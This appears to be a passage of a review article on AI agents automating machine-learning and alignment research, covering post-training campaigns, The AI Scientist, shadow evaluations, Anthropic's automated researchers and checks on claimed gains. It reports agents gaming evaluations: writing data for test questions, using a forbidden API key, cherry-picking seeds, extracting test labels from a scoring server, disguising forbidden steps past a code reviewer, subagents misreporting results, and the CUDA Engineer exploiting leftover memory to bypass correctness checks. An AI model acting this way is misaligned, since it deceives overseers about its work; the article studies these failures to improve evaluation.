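Even with these limits, this is a strong result. Four agents took a raw model to the level of a commercial release in less than five days by combining methods that people had already invented. The hidden test makes it hard to dismiss the result as overfitting. Zhou and colleagues have run only one such campaign, with one base model, so nobody knows how often it would go this well.

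### Agents that stick to their first plan

Lim and colleagues studied 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to see whether agents change course when a plan isn't working. They counted a change of strategy when an agent switched its training algorithm, source of data or sequence of stages between consecutive training runs. Adjusting the learning rate or reformatting the data did not count. Only 74 of the 3,557 transitions between training runs, or 2.1%, were changes of strategy.

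The first plan depended more on the agent than on the task. In runs where Lim and colleagues could identify the first strategy, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, started by fine-tuning all the weights 72% of the time. OpenAI's Codex started by training a small add-on, which uses less compute, 90% of the time. Agents rarely switched even on AIME 2025, where their models solved almost none of the problems. The 2.1% figure may be a little low because the logs often did not show where the data came from, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

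Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for recording its experiments, a library of advice on training, and a second agent that diagnosed each model and suggested improvements. The models Claude trained with this help closed 75% of the gap between the base model and the official one, compared with 49% without it. In one run on each of three benchmarks, Claude adopted all 22 suggestions about details such as settings and output format, but none of the 21 suggestions to change strategy.

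The 21 refusals include repeats of the same suggestion, so they represent fewer than 21 separate decisions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the adviser recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 evaluations. The agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and instead trained 14 versions with supervised fine-tuning.

A person can break this pattern by naming a different method. Lim and colleagues took three finished runs, went back to a point partway through, and restarted each one with a new instruction and the same remaining time:

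| Benchmark | Agent's original continuation | Told to reconsider its strategy | Told to switch to a named method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

(The 48.0% comes from only 150 questions, and the two outer AIME columns allowed eight attempts per problem.)

The gain of 17.44 points on GSM8K is the largest of the three and comes from a single run. Lim and colleagues picked the restart points and the new methods after they had seen the original runs stall. The experiment shows that a better approach was available, but it can't be used to estimate how much a person's advice would add on average, because a person advising a live run would not know how it would turn out.

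Lim and colleagues conclude that the missing step is the agent's decision to switch strategies. The HumanEval run supports this, since the agent had both the advice and the code. But the instruction that worked also specified what to switch to, and an agent told only to reconsider kept its old strategy every time. Knowing which alternative is promising may therefore matter as much as being willing to try one.

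Advice given before the run started helped less. For AIME 2025, a reviewer told the agent to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning. It did, reached its best score early, and then spent the rest of the run adjusting settings without matching that score.

### Why Athanor's agents changed methods

Athanor seems at first to contradict the 2.1% figure. Its agents moved from fine-tuning to GRPO, then to merging and self-distillation, without being told to, and several of those moves would count as changes of strategy.

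The compute budget explains part of the difference. Agent 4's main reinforcement learning run took 68.5 GPU-hours, almost seven times the ten GPU-hours an agent gets for an entire PostTrainBench run. With so little compute, staying with fine-tuning is often sensible. But the budget can't be the whole explanation, because Lim and colleagues' own experiments allowed 40 GPU-hours, and switching to GRPO improved results within the time that was left.

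Athanor also made it easy to switch methods, because its starter code included working versions of fine-tuning, GRPO and merging. An agent in PostTrainBench has to build each of these itself and risks ending up with nothing. Athanor's agents were newer, too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

Athanor's agents also used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the usual sequence for training reasoning models, including Olmo 3. Moving to the second stage therefore didn't require them to conclude that their plan had failed. When they did have to question a decision, they behaved much more like the agents in PostTrainBench. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets and, until the end, kept building on the source they had chosen in the first hour.

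Agent 3 did notice this at hour 36 and trained a new model on different data. The new model got stuck near 55 when the team's best was near 62, so Agent 3 dropped it after about ten hours. That was reasonable on the evidence, and the original data may have been better. But the team's best model had already been tuned for a day and a half, so the comparison can't show which data was better.

The two studies suggest that agents can carry out a long, standard plan well if the tools are ready, but are poor at recognising when the plan itself is at fault. This weakness matters little when the standard plan is good, as it was for Qwen3-4B-Base, but it would matter more on a problem with no standard plan.

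### Systems that push agents to explore

*TrainExplorer* tries to make agents consider alternatives from the start. A planning agent first searches a library of more than 300 papers and lists data sources and training methods that suit the task. A second agent picks one change, a third writes and runs the code, and a fourth compares the result with the previous version. Each round changes only one part of the process so that the agents can tell what caused a gain or loss.

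With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, *TrainExplorer* reports a PostTrainBench score of 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code using the same model. Its agents changed strategy in 37.5% of transitions, while Claude Code did so in 9.5%. The paper counts changes differently from Lim and colleagues, so the 9.5% doesn't contradict their 2.1%. On the smallest base model, removing the planning step lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the rule about changing one part at a time lowered it by 3.6 points.

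The system also chose each final model by its evaluation score during the search, which favours versions that scored well by luck. The planning step gives the agents useful knowledge as well as a reason to switch, so the higher score doesn't prove that switching more often helped. Still, the comparison is encouraging because it keeps the underlying model the same.

A-Evolve-Training, another system from 2026, works on a larger scale. According to a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, it post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds without human decisions, and its developers also ran it on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. This is evidence that such a loop is not limited to small models. However, it had no final test completely separate from the search, so its gains are harder to interpret than Athanor's.

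### Choices for whoever sets up a campaign

An agent should be able to read its model's answers as well as its scores. Agent 3 could not have discovered the repetition loops from a score of 49.7. But an agent that sees the test questions may write training data for those exact questions, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in PostTrainBench. Athanor's hidden suite handles this well, because tuning a model to the visible questions gains nothing on the hidden ones. The hidden questions should come from different sources where possible. Athanor's visible and hidden logic tests were two halves of the same puzzle set, so they show less about how well the skill transfers.

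Important rules should be enforced in software. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had been told not to use the API, but it still had a working key. It is safer to give the agent no key, block downloads of finished models, and filter every new dataset before the agent can use it. The instructions should state the goal. Athanor's agents lost most of a day of cooperation because their instructions left out how the team would be judged.

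The scoring program should run where the agent can't edit it, and people should fix its settings in advance. Those settings can change which model scores highest. Under Athanor's original limits, Qwen's reasoning model scored zero in ALFWorld because it used up its 256 tokens per step before choosing an action, and its average fell below the instruct model's. Running the strongest reference models through the evaluation before the campaign would have exposed this. The rule for choosing the final model should also require several evaluations of each finalist. When Athanor's agents retested 23 of their best models, the first score had been too high for 19.

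The best number of agents is less clear. In Athanor, the best model that one agent trained alone scored 61.7, and merging models from several agents raised the score to 65.5. But Zhou and colleagues did not test one agent with all 32 GPUs, and a single agent could also train several models and merge them. Four copies of the same model add less variety than four researchers would, and in Athanor all four chose the same data. Using different models or assigning each agent a different main dataset at the start might help, but Zhou and colleagues tested neither.

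The best time for a person to step in is probably partway through, once the score has stopped rising. Athanor's best score passed 60 within the first day, and the next three days added about seven points. A person reading the record after the first day could have seen that all four agents depended on one dataset and asked for a fair comparison with another. The request should name the alternative, because a general instruction to reconsider did not work in any of Lim and colleagues' three trials.

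The person's idea may also be wrong. If there is enough computing time, it is worth copying the current model and letting one agent continue as before while another tries the new method with the same budget. In a campaign like Athanor, giving each agent eight GPUs for 12 hours would cost about $670 in total.

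## Carrying out a research project from question to paper

Agents in a post-training campaign have a specific score to raise, but many research questions don't come with one. For example, someone studying whether a model's personality can be broken down into separate traits has to decide which traits to test, how to measure them and when to give up on an approach. Researchers have tested whether agents can make these decisions by having them take a question through to a finished paper.

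### The AI Scientist

The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, described it in *Nature* in March 2026. In the main version, a person supplies only a broad topic, and the system goes through four phases:

1. *Ideas.* OpenAI's o3 proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing papers.
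2. *Experiments.* Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code from scratch and runs it, trying many versions.
3. *Writing.* The system fills in a conference template from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
4. *Review.* Another model, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper.

The experiments form a tree in which each node holds a plan, a script and its results. If a script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. If the script runs, a model that can read images checks the plots. The system then extends several promising nodes at once. In one run, the idea was to stop an image classifier from relying on shortcuts. The first node used handwritten digits whose colours revealed the correct label, and later nodes added photographs of faces and birds.

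The search starts with a working prototype, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. People wrote the rules for when each stage ends. The prototype stage ends when the code runs, tuning ends when training is stable on at least two datasets, and the last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. These rules discard weak versions of an experiment, but none of them ends a project because its idea is poor.

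### A reviewer that accepts too much

The Automated Reviewer uses o4-mini to write five reviews of a paper and then combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those made by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which may have been in o4-mini's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025.

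For a human comparison, they used an experiment from 2021 in which another conference, NeurIPS, sent the same papers to two committees. One committee's decisions matched the other's with a balanced accuracy of 66%. Lu and colleagues conclude that their reviewer performs about as well as people, though they acknowledge that the two conferences received different papers. But the errors behind the two figures are very different:

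| Reviewer | Rejects a paper that was originally accepted | Accepts a paper that was originally rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 17% | 52% |
| Second human committee | 52% | 17% |

Suppose 30 of 100 submissions deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 25 of them and 36 of the other 70, so only 41% of the papers it accepted would deserve acceptance. The human committee would accept 14 good papers and 12 weak ones, so 55% of its accepted papers would deserve acceptance. The Automated Reviewer is therefore better suited to discarding the worst papers than to confirming that a paper is good.

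Lu and colleagues also used the reviewer to show that newer models and more computing time lead to better papers. That trend is still informative if the reviewer is equally lenient towards all the papers, but it can't show that any particular paper meets a conference's standard.

### Three papers at a workshop

To get human reviews, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and the limitations of deep learning. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the top-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it, as it had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

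Sakana AI describes the papers as "unedited", and nobody changed the ideas, code or text. But people picked the most promising outputs at every stage, and they chose the final three for their fit with the workshop, correct code and proper formatting. Lu and colleagues answer that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers among others, at a higher total cost. This is a good answer to whether the system can write such a paper at all. It is less helpful to someone who wants to hand over the work, because a person still has to find the good paper among the rest. The success rate of one in three also applies only to papers that people had already selected.

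The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. The main conference accepted 32%. In their own review, Lu and colleagues judged that one of the papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. They say the system's common problems include underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise this way of testing for two reasons. Conference reviewing is so inconsistent that about half of the papers NeurIPS accepted would have been rejected if it had repeated the process. And since generating papers is cheap, a developer could submit many and announce only the successes. The inconsistency of reviewing makes The AI Scientist's single acceptance weak evidence. Selective reporting is not a problem in this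 case, since its developers reported all three submissions and say they tried no other venue.

Lu and colleagues reply more broadly that such systems tend to improve quickly once they begin to work. Their paper used models from 2025. The following year, Kirgis and colleagues tested a much newer model and used stricter judges.

### Two unpublished questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the result. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

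They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asked whether a model's personality can be described and controlled as a set of traits by changing its weights. The goal of the other paper was an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm had to use TabPFN's internal workings and work without the correct answers.

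Each question went to Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source agent system called OpenClaw. It had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of API credit and a separate budget for GPUs. It could also get feedback on its drafts from a copy of itself that saw only the finished PDF, and from outside AI reviewing tools. An author of each original paper gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
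|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments and repaired almost everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question on this had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix. The original authors were also impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

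Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking either. The Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method even though the result overturned its main claim. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

### Where the agents' judgment failed

The agents were too quick to drop good ideas. The Personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but settled on one after five hours. The TabPFN agent ran small tests on six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of designing a better test, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind requested could beat simpler methods.

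Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but a handful of failures can't show that nothing else would.

The Personas agent's worst mistake was its choice of what to measure. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model could score well by picking up cheerful vocabulary, without its personality changing in any deeper way. The agent had also chosen the five main traits by hand, and some results no longer held when it expanded the set to ten.

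The agents had received warnings about these problems. The AI reviewer questioned the Personas paper's word lists and choice of traits, much as the human reviewer later did. It never recommended accepting either paper, but it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision without changing its basic approach. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

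Both agents also left most of their API budgets unspent. The Personas agent used just over a third and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check the balance at any time and had instructions to use what remained. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent system, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems. Unlike the first agent, this one spent its budget too quickly. It used the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing. It found a dataset with a real change over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Kirgis and colleagues still judged its experiments too small and its contribution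 not new.

### What two rejections can support

Two cases can't establish how often agents would succeed. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that estimate was right, both papers would be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The detailed record of how the projects failed is stronger evidence, since the same mistakes appeared with two models and two agent systems.

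The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, wrote in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper". The criticism may be fair, but only a reviewer with his own paper on the question could have made it. The agents also had to submit something, so an agent that found nothing had little choice but to write up a negative result.

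There was no human comparison. The original authors had months and far more GPU time, and a researcher given the same question and six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. But lack of time doesn't easily explain the result, because both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, doubts that "hill climbing at scale" alone can produce it but is "very open" to the possibility that the limits on judgment and creativity could shift quickly, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The team plans to test newer models, so the result is best read as a description of agents in mid-2026.

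### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic has had much better results with automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making models safer. Its projects came with a score. The first, from April 2026, dealt with weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face when supervising systems more capable than themselves.

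Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. In the main task, the models had to say which of two chat answers was better. The score was the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy when trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

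If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. (These numbers are invented.)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 0.75 on its own, kept only the half of the training examples that looked most trustworthy. It chose them partly by checking whether the teacher had given the same label to other examples that the student represented similarly.

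The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which favours lucky results and encourages cheating. Some picked the random seeds that happened to score best. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, which let it skip the teacher. Anthropic has also reported that Claude extracted test labels from the server. This is possible when a server returns exact scores, because an agent can change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up.

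The gains also depended on the setting. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods, though not the best, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The Decoder reported that the results had "vanished in production", which slightly overstates the finding, because the team tested only that method there, with one simple way of getting the model's judgments. But nobody has yet shown that the gains hold at that scale.

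### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read the literature and earlier results, described a method in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could not train it on answers from Claude or any other stronger model.

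Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. This makes it harder to win by fixing a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

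The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The cleanest test was Petri, a tool that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, because Chen and colleagues did not use it to choose the top methods. On Petri, the trained models did better on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

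A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer that had to approve their code. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents, though, so it may have missed some kinds of cheating.

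### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and the team then implemented the ideas and trained models with them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people never saw a result, so they could not fix a bad setting or try something else, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which is likely to happen when nobody can debug a first attempt. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of the human ideas. The agents' advantage over the best human idea was 20%, according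 to the same summary.

Anthropic treats the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for dividing the work: agents would find promising methods and people would refine them. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. In a separate test, starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, training on about 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Unlike in the main experiments, the agent was also trying to raise the Petri score itself. Anthropic's claim that the new procedure was about 15,000 times more efficient compares two very different jobs, because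 the released model's training had to deal with far more than these ten failures.

### Why the outcomes differ

| Project | Feedback during the work | Length | Final judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Models' opinions of results and plots | Several hours to over 15 | Workshop reviewers | 1 of 3 papers passed |
| Shadow evaluations | AI reviews of drafts | 6 days | Authors of papers on the same questions | 0 of 2 passed |
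| Weak-to-strong supervision | A score | 5 days | The same score | 0.97, against 0.23 for people |
| Ten alignment failures | A score | Up to 48 hours | Unseen benchmark and Petri | Improvement on all 10 |

The shadow evaluations and the August study both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model doesn't explain the contrast between them, and neither does money. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000 in API fees at Chen and colleagues' estimate of $4 an hour, while each agent in the shadow evaluations had $3,000 and left most of it unspent.

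Project length probably mattered a little. The agents in the shadow evaluations gradually lost track of their instructions. The August study avoided this by starting a fresh session for every attempt, with a notes file to carry over what the agent had learned. But the weak-to-strong project succeeded over five days, and the worst decisions in the shadow evaluations came within the first 14 hours.

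The judges' standards explain more. Nobody asked whether the August methods were original enough for a conference, and many would have struggled to meet that standard. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% were versions of one published technique. A reviewer like Nguyen, who marked down the TabPFN paper for repeating earlier work, might have rejected them too. Different standards may also explain why an older system's negative result passed review at a workshop while a newer model's negative results did not satisfy experts. But the TabPFN agent's conclusion would have been no sounder under a more lenient judge.

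The clear score seems to be the most important difference, because it settled the two decisions that the agents in the shadow evaluations got wrong. People had already chosen and validated the benchmarks, so the agents did not have to decide what to measure. They could also see from the scores when an approach had stopped working. On jailbreaks, for example, they moved from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning once preference tuning performed better. An agent gets much less guidance from an AI review that says "weak reject" ten times in a row.

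A score isn't always enough, since agents in InnovationEval had one and still fell far short of the human method. The August agents started from models with obvious faults, which leave much more room for improvement than a strong baseline does.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. One way would be to give agents the TabPFN question again, this time with datasets on which the loss of accuracy is already known and a score for how well an alarm detects it. If the agents then found a good alarm, the missing score would be the likely reason for the first failure. The original authors could also review the short papers from the August study, to see how much the results depend on the judge.

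For someone who has to hand over a project now, building such a test first is probably the best use of human time. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Where no good test exists, a person should at least approve the main measure before the large experiments start and check the evidence before the agent abandons any approach. In the TabPFN project, that would have meant six short checks in the first 14 hours.

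This kind of supervision will get harder as the agents' papers improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone falsely confident that a system is safe. The two papers in the shadow evaluations were easy to reject, but a well-written paper with the same circular measurement might be harder to reject.

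## Checking that a claimed improvement is real

An agent usually reports an improvement as a higher score and an explanation of why it went up. Luck, leaked answers or a faulty test can raise the score, and the explanation can be wrong even when the score is right. Seven checks catch most of these problems, and each catches a different kind of false claim.

### Seven checks, in order

1. *Rerun with new random seeds.* The seed determines things like the starting weights and the order of the training data. Train the old and new versions several times each, with seeds that nobody used in the search, and compare the averages. This catches lucky runs, like the ones agents in InnovationEval got by repeating almost identical training.
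2. *Test on held-out material.* Use questions that played no part in any decision, including the choice of which candidate to keep. This catches a method that works only on the questions used to develop it. If someone sees the result and goes back to tuning, those questions are no longer held out.
3. *Search the training data for test items.* Look for long runs of shared words, then for close paraphrases. This catches a model that has memorised the answers. Disguised copies, such as the coding problems with renamed functions in PostTrainBench, can escape the search, so it also helps to write some new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops.
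4. *Remove one component at a time.* Retrain without each part of the method in turn. If the score stays the same, that part probably wasn't responsible for the gain. This catches a false explanation of a real improvement. Two parts can do the same job, in which case removing either one changes nothing, so try removing both before dismissing them.
5. *Compare at equal compute and time.* Give both methods the same hardware, the same hours and the same number of attempts at tuning. This catches a gain that came from longer training or from a neglected baseline.
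6. *Repeat at a larger scale.* This catches a gain that exists only in small models or short runs.
7. *Look for the same idea in earlier work.* This catches a rediscovery presented as an invention.

This order saves work. Removing components takes many training runs, which are wasted if the gain was luck, and the larger run usually takes the most compute of any step. If the claim is that the method is new, the literature search should come first because it takes very little work. Otherwise it comes last.

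### How picking the best of 64 creates a gain

Suppose an agent tries 64 changes and none of them has any effect, so every version has a true score of 50. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The agent measures each version once and keeps the one with the highest measured score.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that one of them is less than z standard deviations above zero is Φ(z), and the chance that all 64 are is Φ(z)⁶⁴. For z = 2, Φ is 0.977 and the 64th power is 0.23. There is therefore a 77% chance that at least one useless change looks more than 1.6 points better than it is. For z = 3, the chance is only 8%, so the highest error usually lies between two and three standard deviations. Its average is:

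expected highest error = 0.8 × ∫ z × 64 × φ(z) × Φ(z)⁶³ dz ≈ 0.8 × 2.34 ≈ 1.9 points

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. The winner will score about 51.9, and the agent will report a 1.9-point gain that doesn't exist.

Measuring the winner again removes the bias, because the new errors did not affect which version won. Five new runs will average about 50, give or take 0.36 (0.8 ÷ √5). The original score has to be left out, since including it would make the average about 0.3 points too high. If the agent instead retests the best eight candidates four times each and picks the highest average, the new winner's score will be about 0.6 points too high, so it needs another set of runs. Athanor's agents ran into the same bias when they retested their best models.

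In a real search, some changes do help. This table shows what happens with the same 64 candidates and the same noise when their true scores also vary:

| Standard deviation of the true scores | Winner's apparent lead over the average candidate | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The first two searches produce almost the same apparent lead, although only the second found a real improvement. Nobody could tell which search did so by looking only at the winning score.

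The baseline needs repeat runs too. With five runs of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a real gain of half a point would be hard to detect. Halving that error takes about 20 runs of each. Few teams can train a large model that many times, and those that can't should make a weaker claim.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Repeat runs remove only errors that vary between runs, so they would not have caught the problem with the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025.

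The system used language models to speed up 250 operations from KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU code. It translated each operation from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into CUDA, which programmers use to write kernels for NVIDIA's chips. It then evolved faster versions. A program checked each kernel's output against the original's and timed both.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.52x, but only across the 186 tasks on which the new kernel was at least as fast as the original. The median for all 250 tasks was 1.34x. On the project page, Lange and colleagues listed much larger speed-ups for individual operations, up to 381x for one and 147x for another, and the company claimed 10 to 100x for common operations.

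Outsiders could not reproduce these gains. According to Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, a Twitter user found the reason by examining some of the published kernels. The system had discovered a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick of this kind. The original code runs first and leaves the correct answer in memory. The new kernel then does nothing, and the evaluation code reads the leftover answer as the new kernel's output. Such a kernel is extremely fast and passes with any seed.

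Before the release, Sakana had already caught the system cheating by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had thrown out the affected results. By 24 February it had acknowledged the new exploit, apologised for the oversight and said it had strengthened the evaluation, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", as quoted in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

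In September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported an average speed-up of 3.13x for a later version of the system on 200 of the tasks. When tasks with known flaws were excluded, the average fell to 1.49x. Because the system had changed, this figure doesn't directly correct any of the February figures, but it is within Ha's range.

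Some of the excluded tasks had flaws unrelated to memory. One type applied a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and then took the mean of those shares. For a list of 100 numbers, the answer is always 0.01, so a kernel can return it without reading the input.

A simple calculation can rule out some false speed-ups. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. If the existing kernel takes 0.2 milliseconds, a replacement that does the full multiplication can be at most about 1.4 times as fast. Running the new kernel before the original would also expose the memory trick, because the correct answer would not be in memory yet.

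Researchers who use Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels still have to screen it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest kernel marked as correct and moved on to the next if a detector classified it as gaming the test.

### Whether a gain survives on a larger model

A gain can be real in a small model and disappear in the large one that a laboratory wants to build. In its 2025 DataDecide project, the Allen Institute for AI tested how often this happens with training data by training models of different sizes on 25 datasets. The better of two datasets for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a test that takes little compute, but the larger models were less than seven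 times the size of the smaller ones, and laboratories often need to predict results for models that are many more times larger than the ones they test.

A better method's lead can shrink as models get larger, even if it stays ahead. Stanford researchers compared ten optimisers in 2025, taking care to tune AdamW, the usual baseline. The best alternatives trained models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

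Changes found by agents have had mixed results in larger tests. Those from Karpathy's agent and Anthropic's August study carried over to somewhat larger models, but the weak-to-strong method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not clearly help. These cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since researchers usually choose their most promising methods for larger tests.

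It is safer to measure a change at three model sizes than at one, retuning the learning rate each time because the best value often depends on the size. Suppose one change cuts training time by 12% at 100 million parameters, 8% at 300 million and 4% at 1 billion, while another cuts it by 5% at every size. An agent that tested only at 100 million parameters would choose the first change, even though it will probably be worthless at 3 billion.

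### 936 agents that reviewed one another's work

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories did research and checked each other's results on a server set up by alphaXiv, a platform for discussing papers. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the study and published it as a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which has not been peer reviewed. The company was evaluating an experiment on its own platform.

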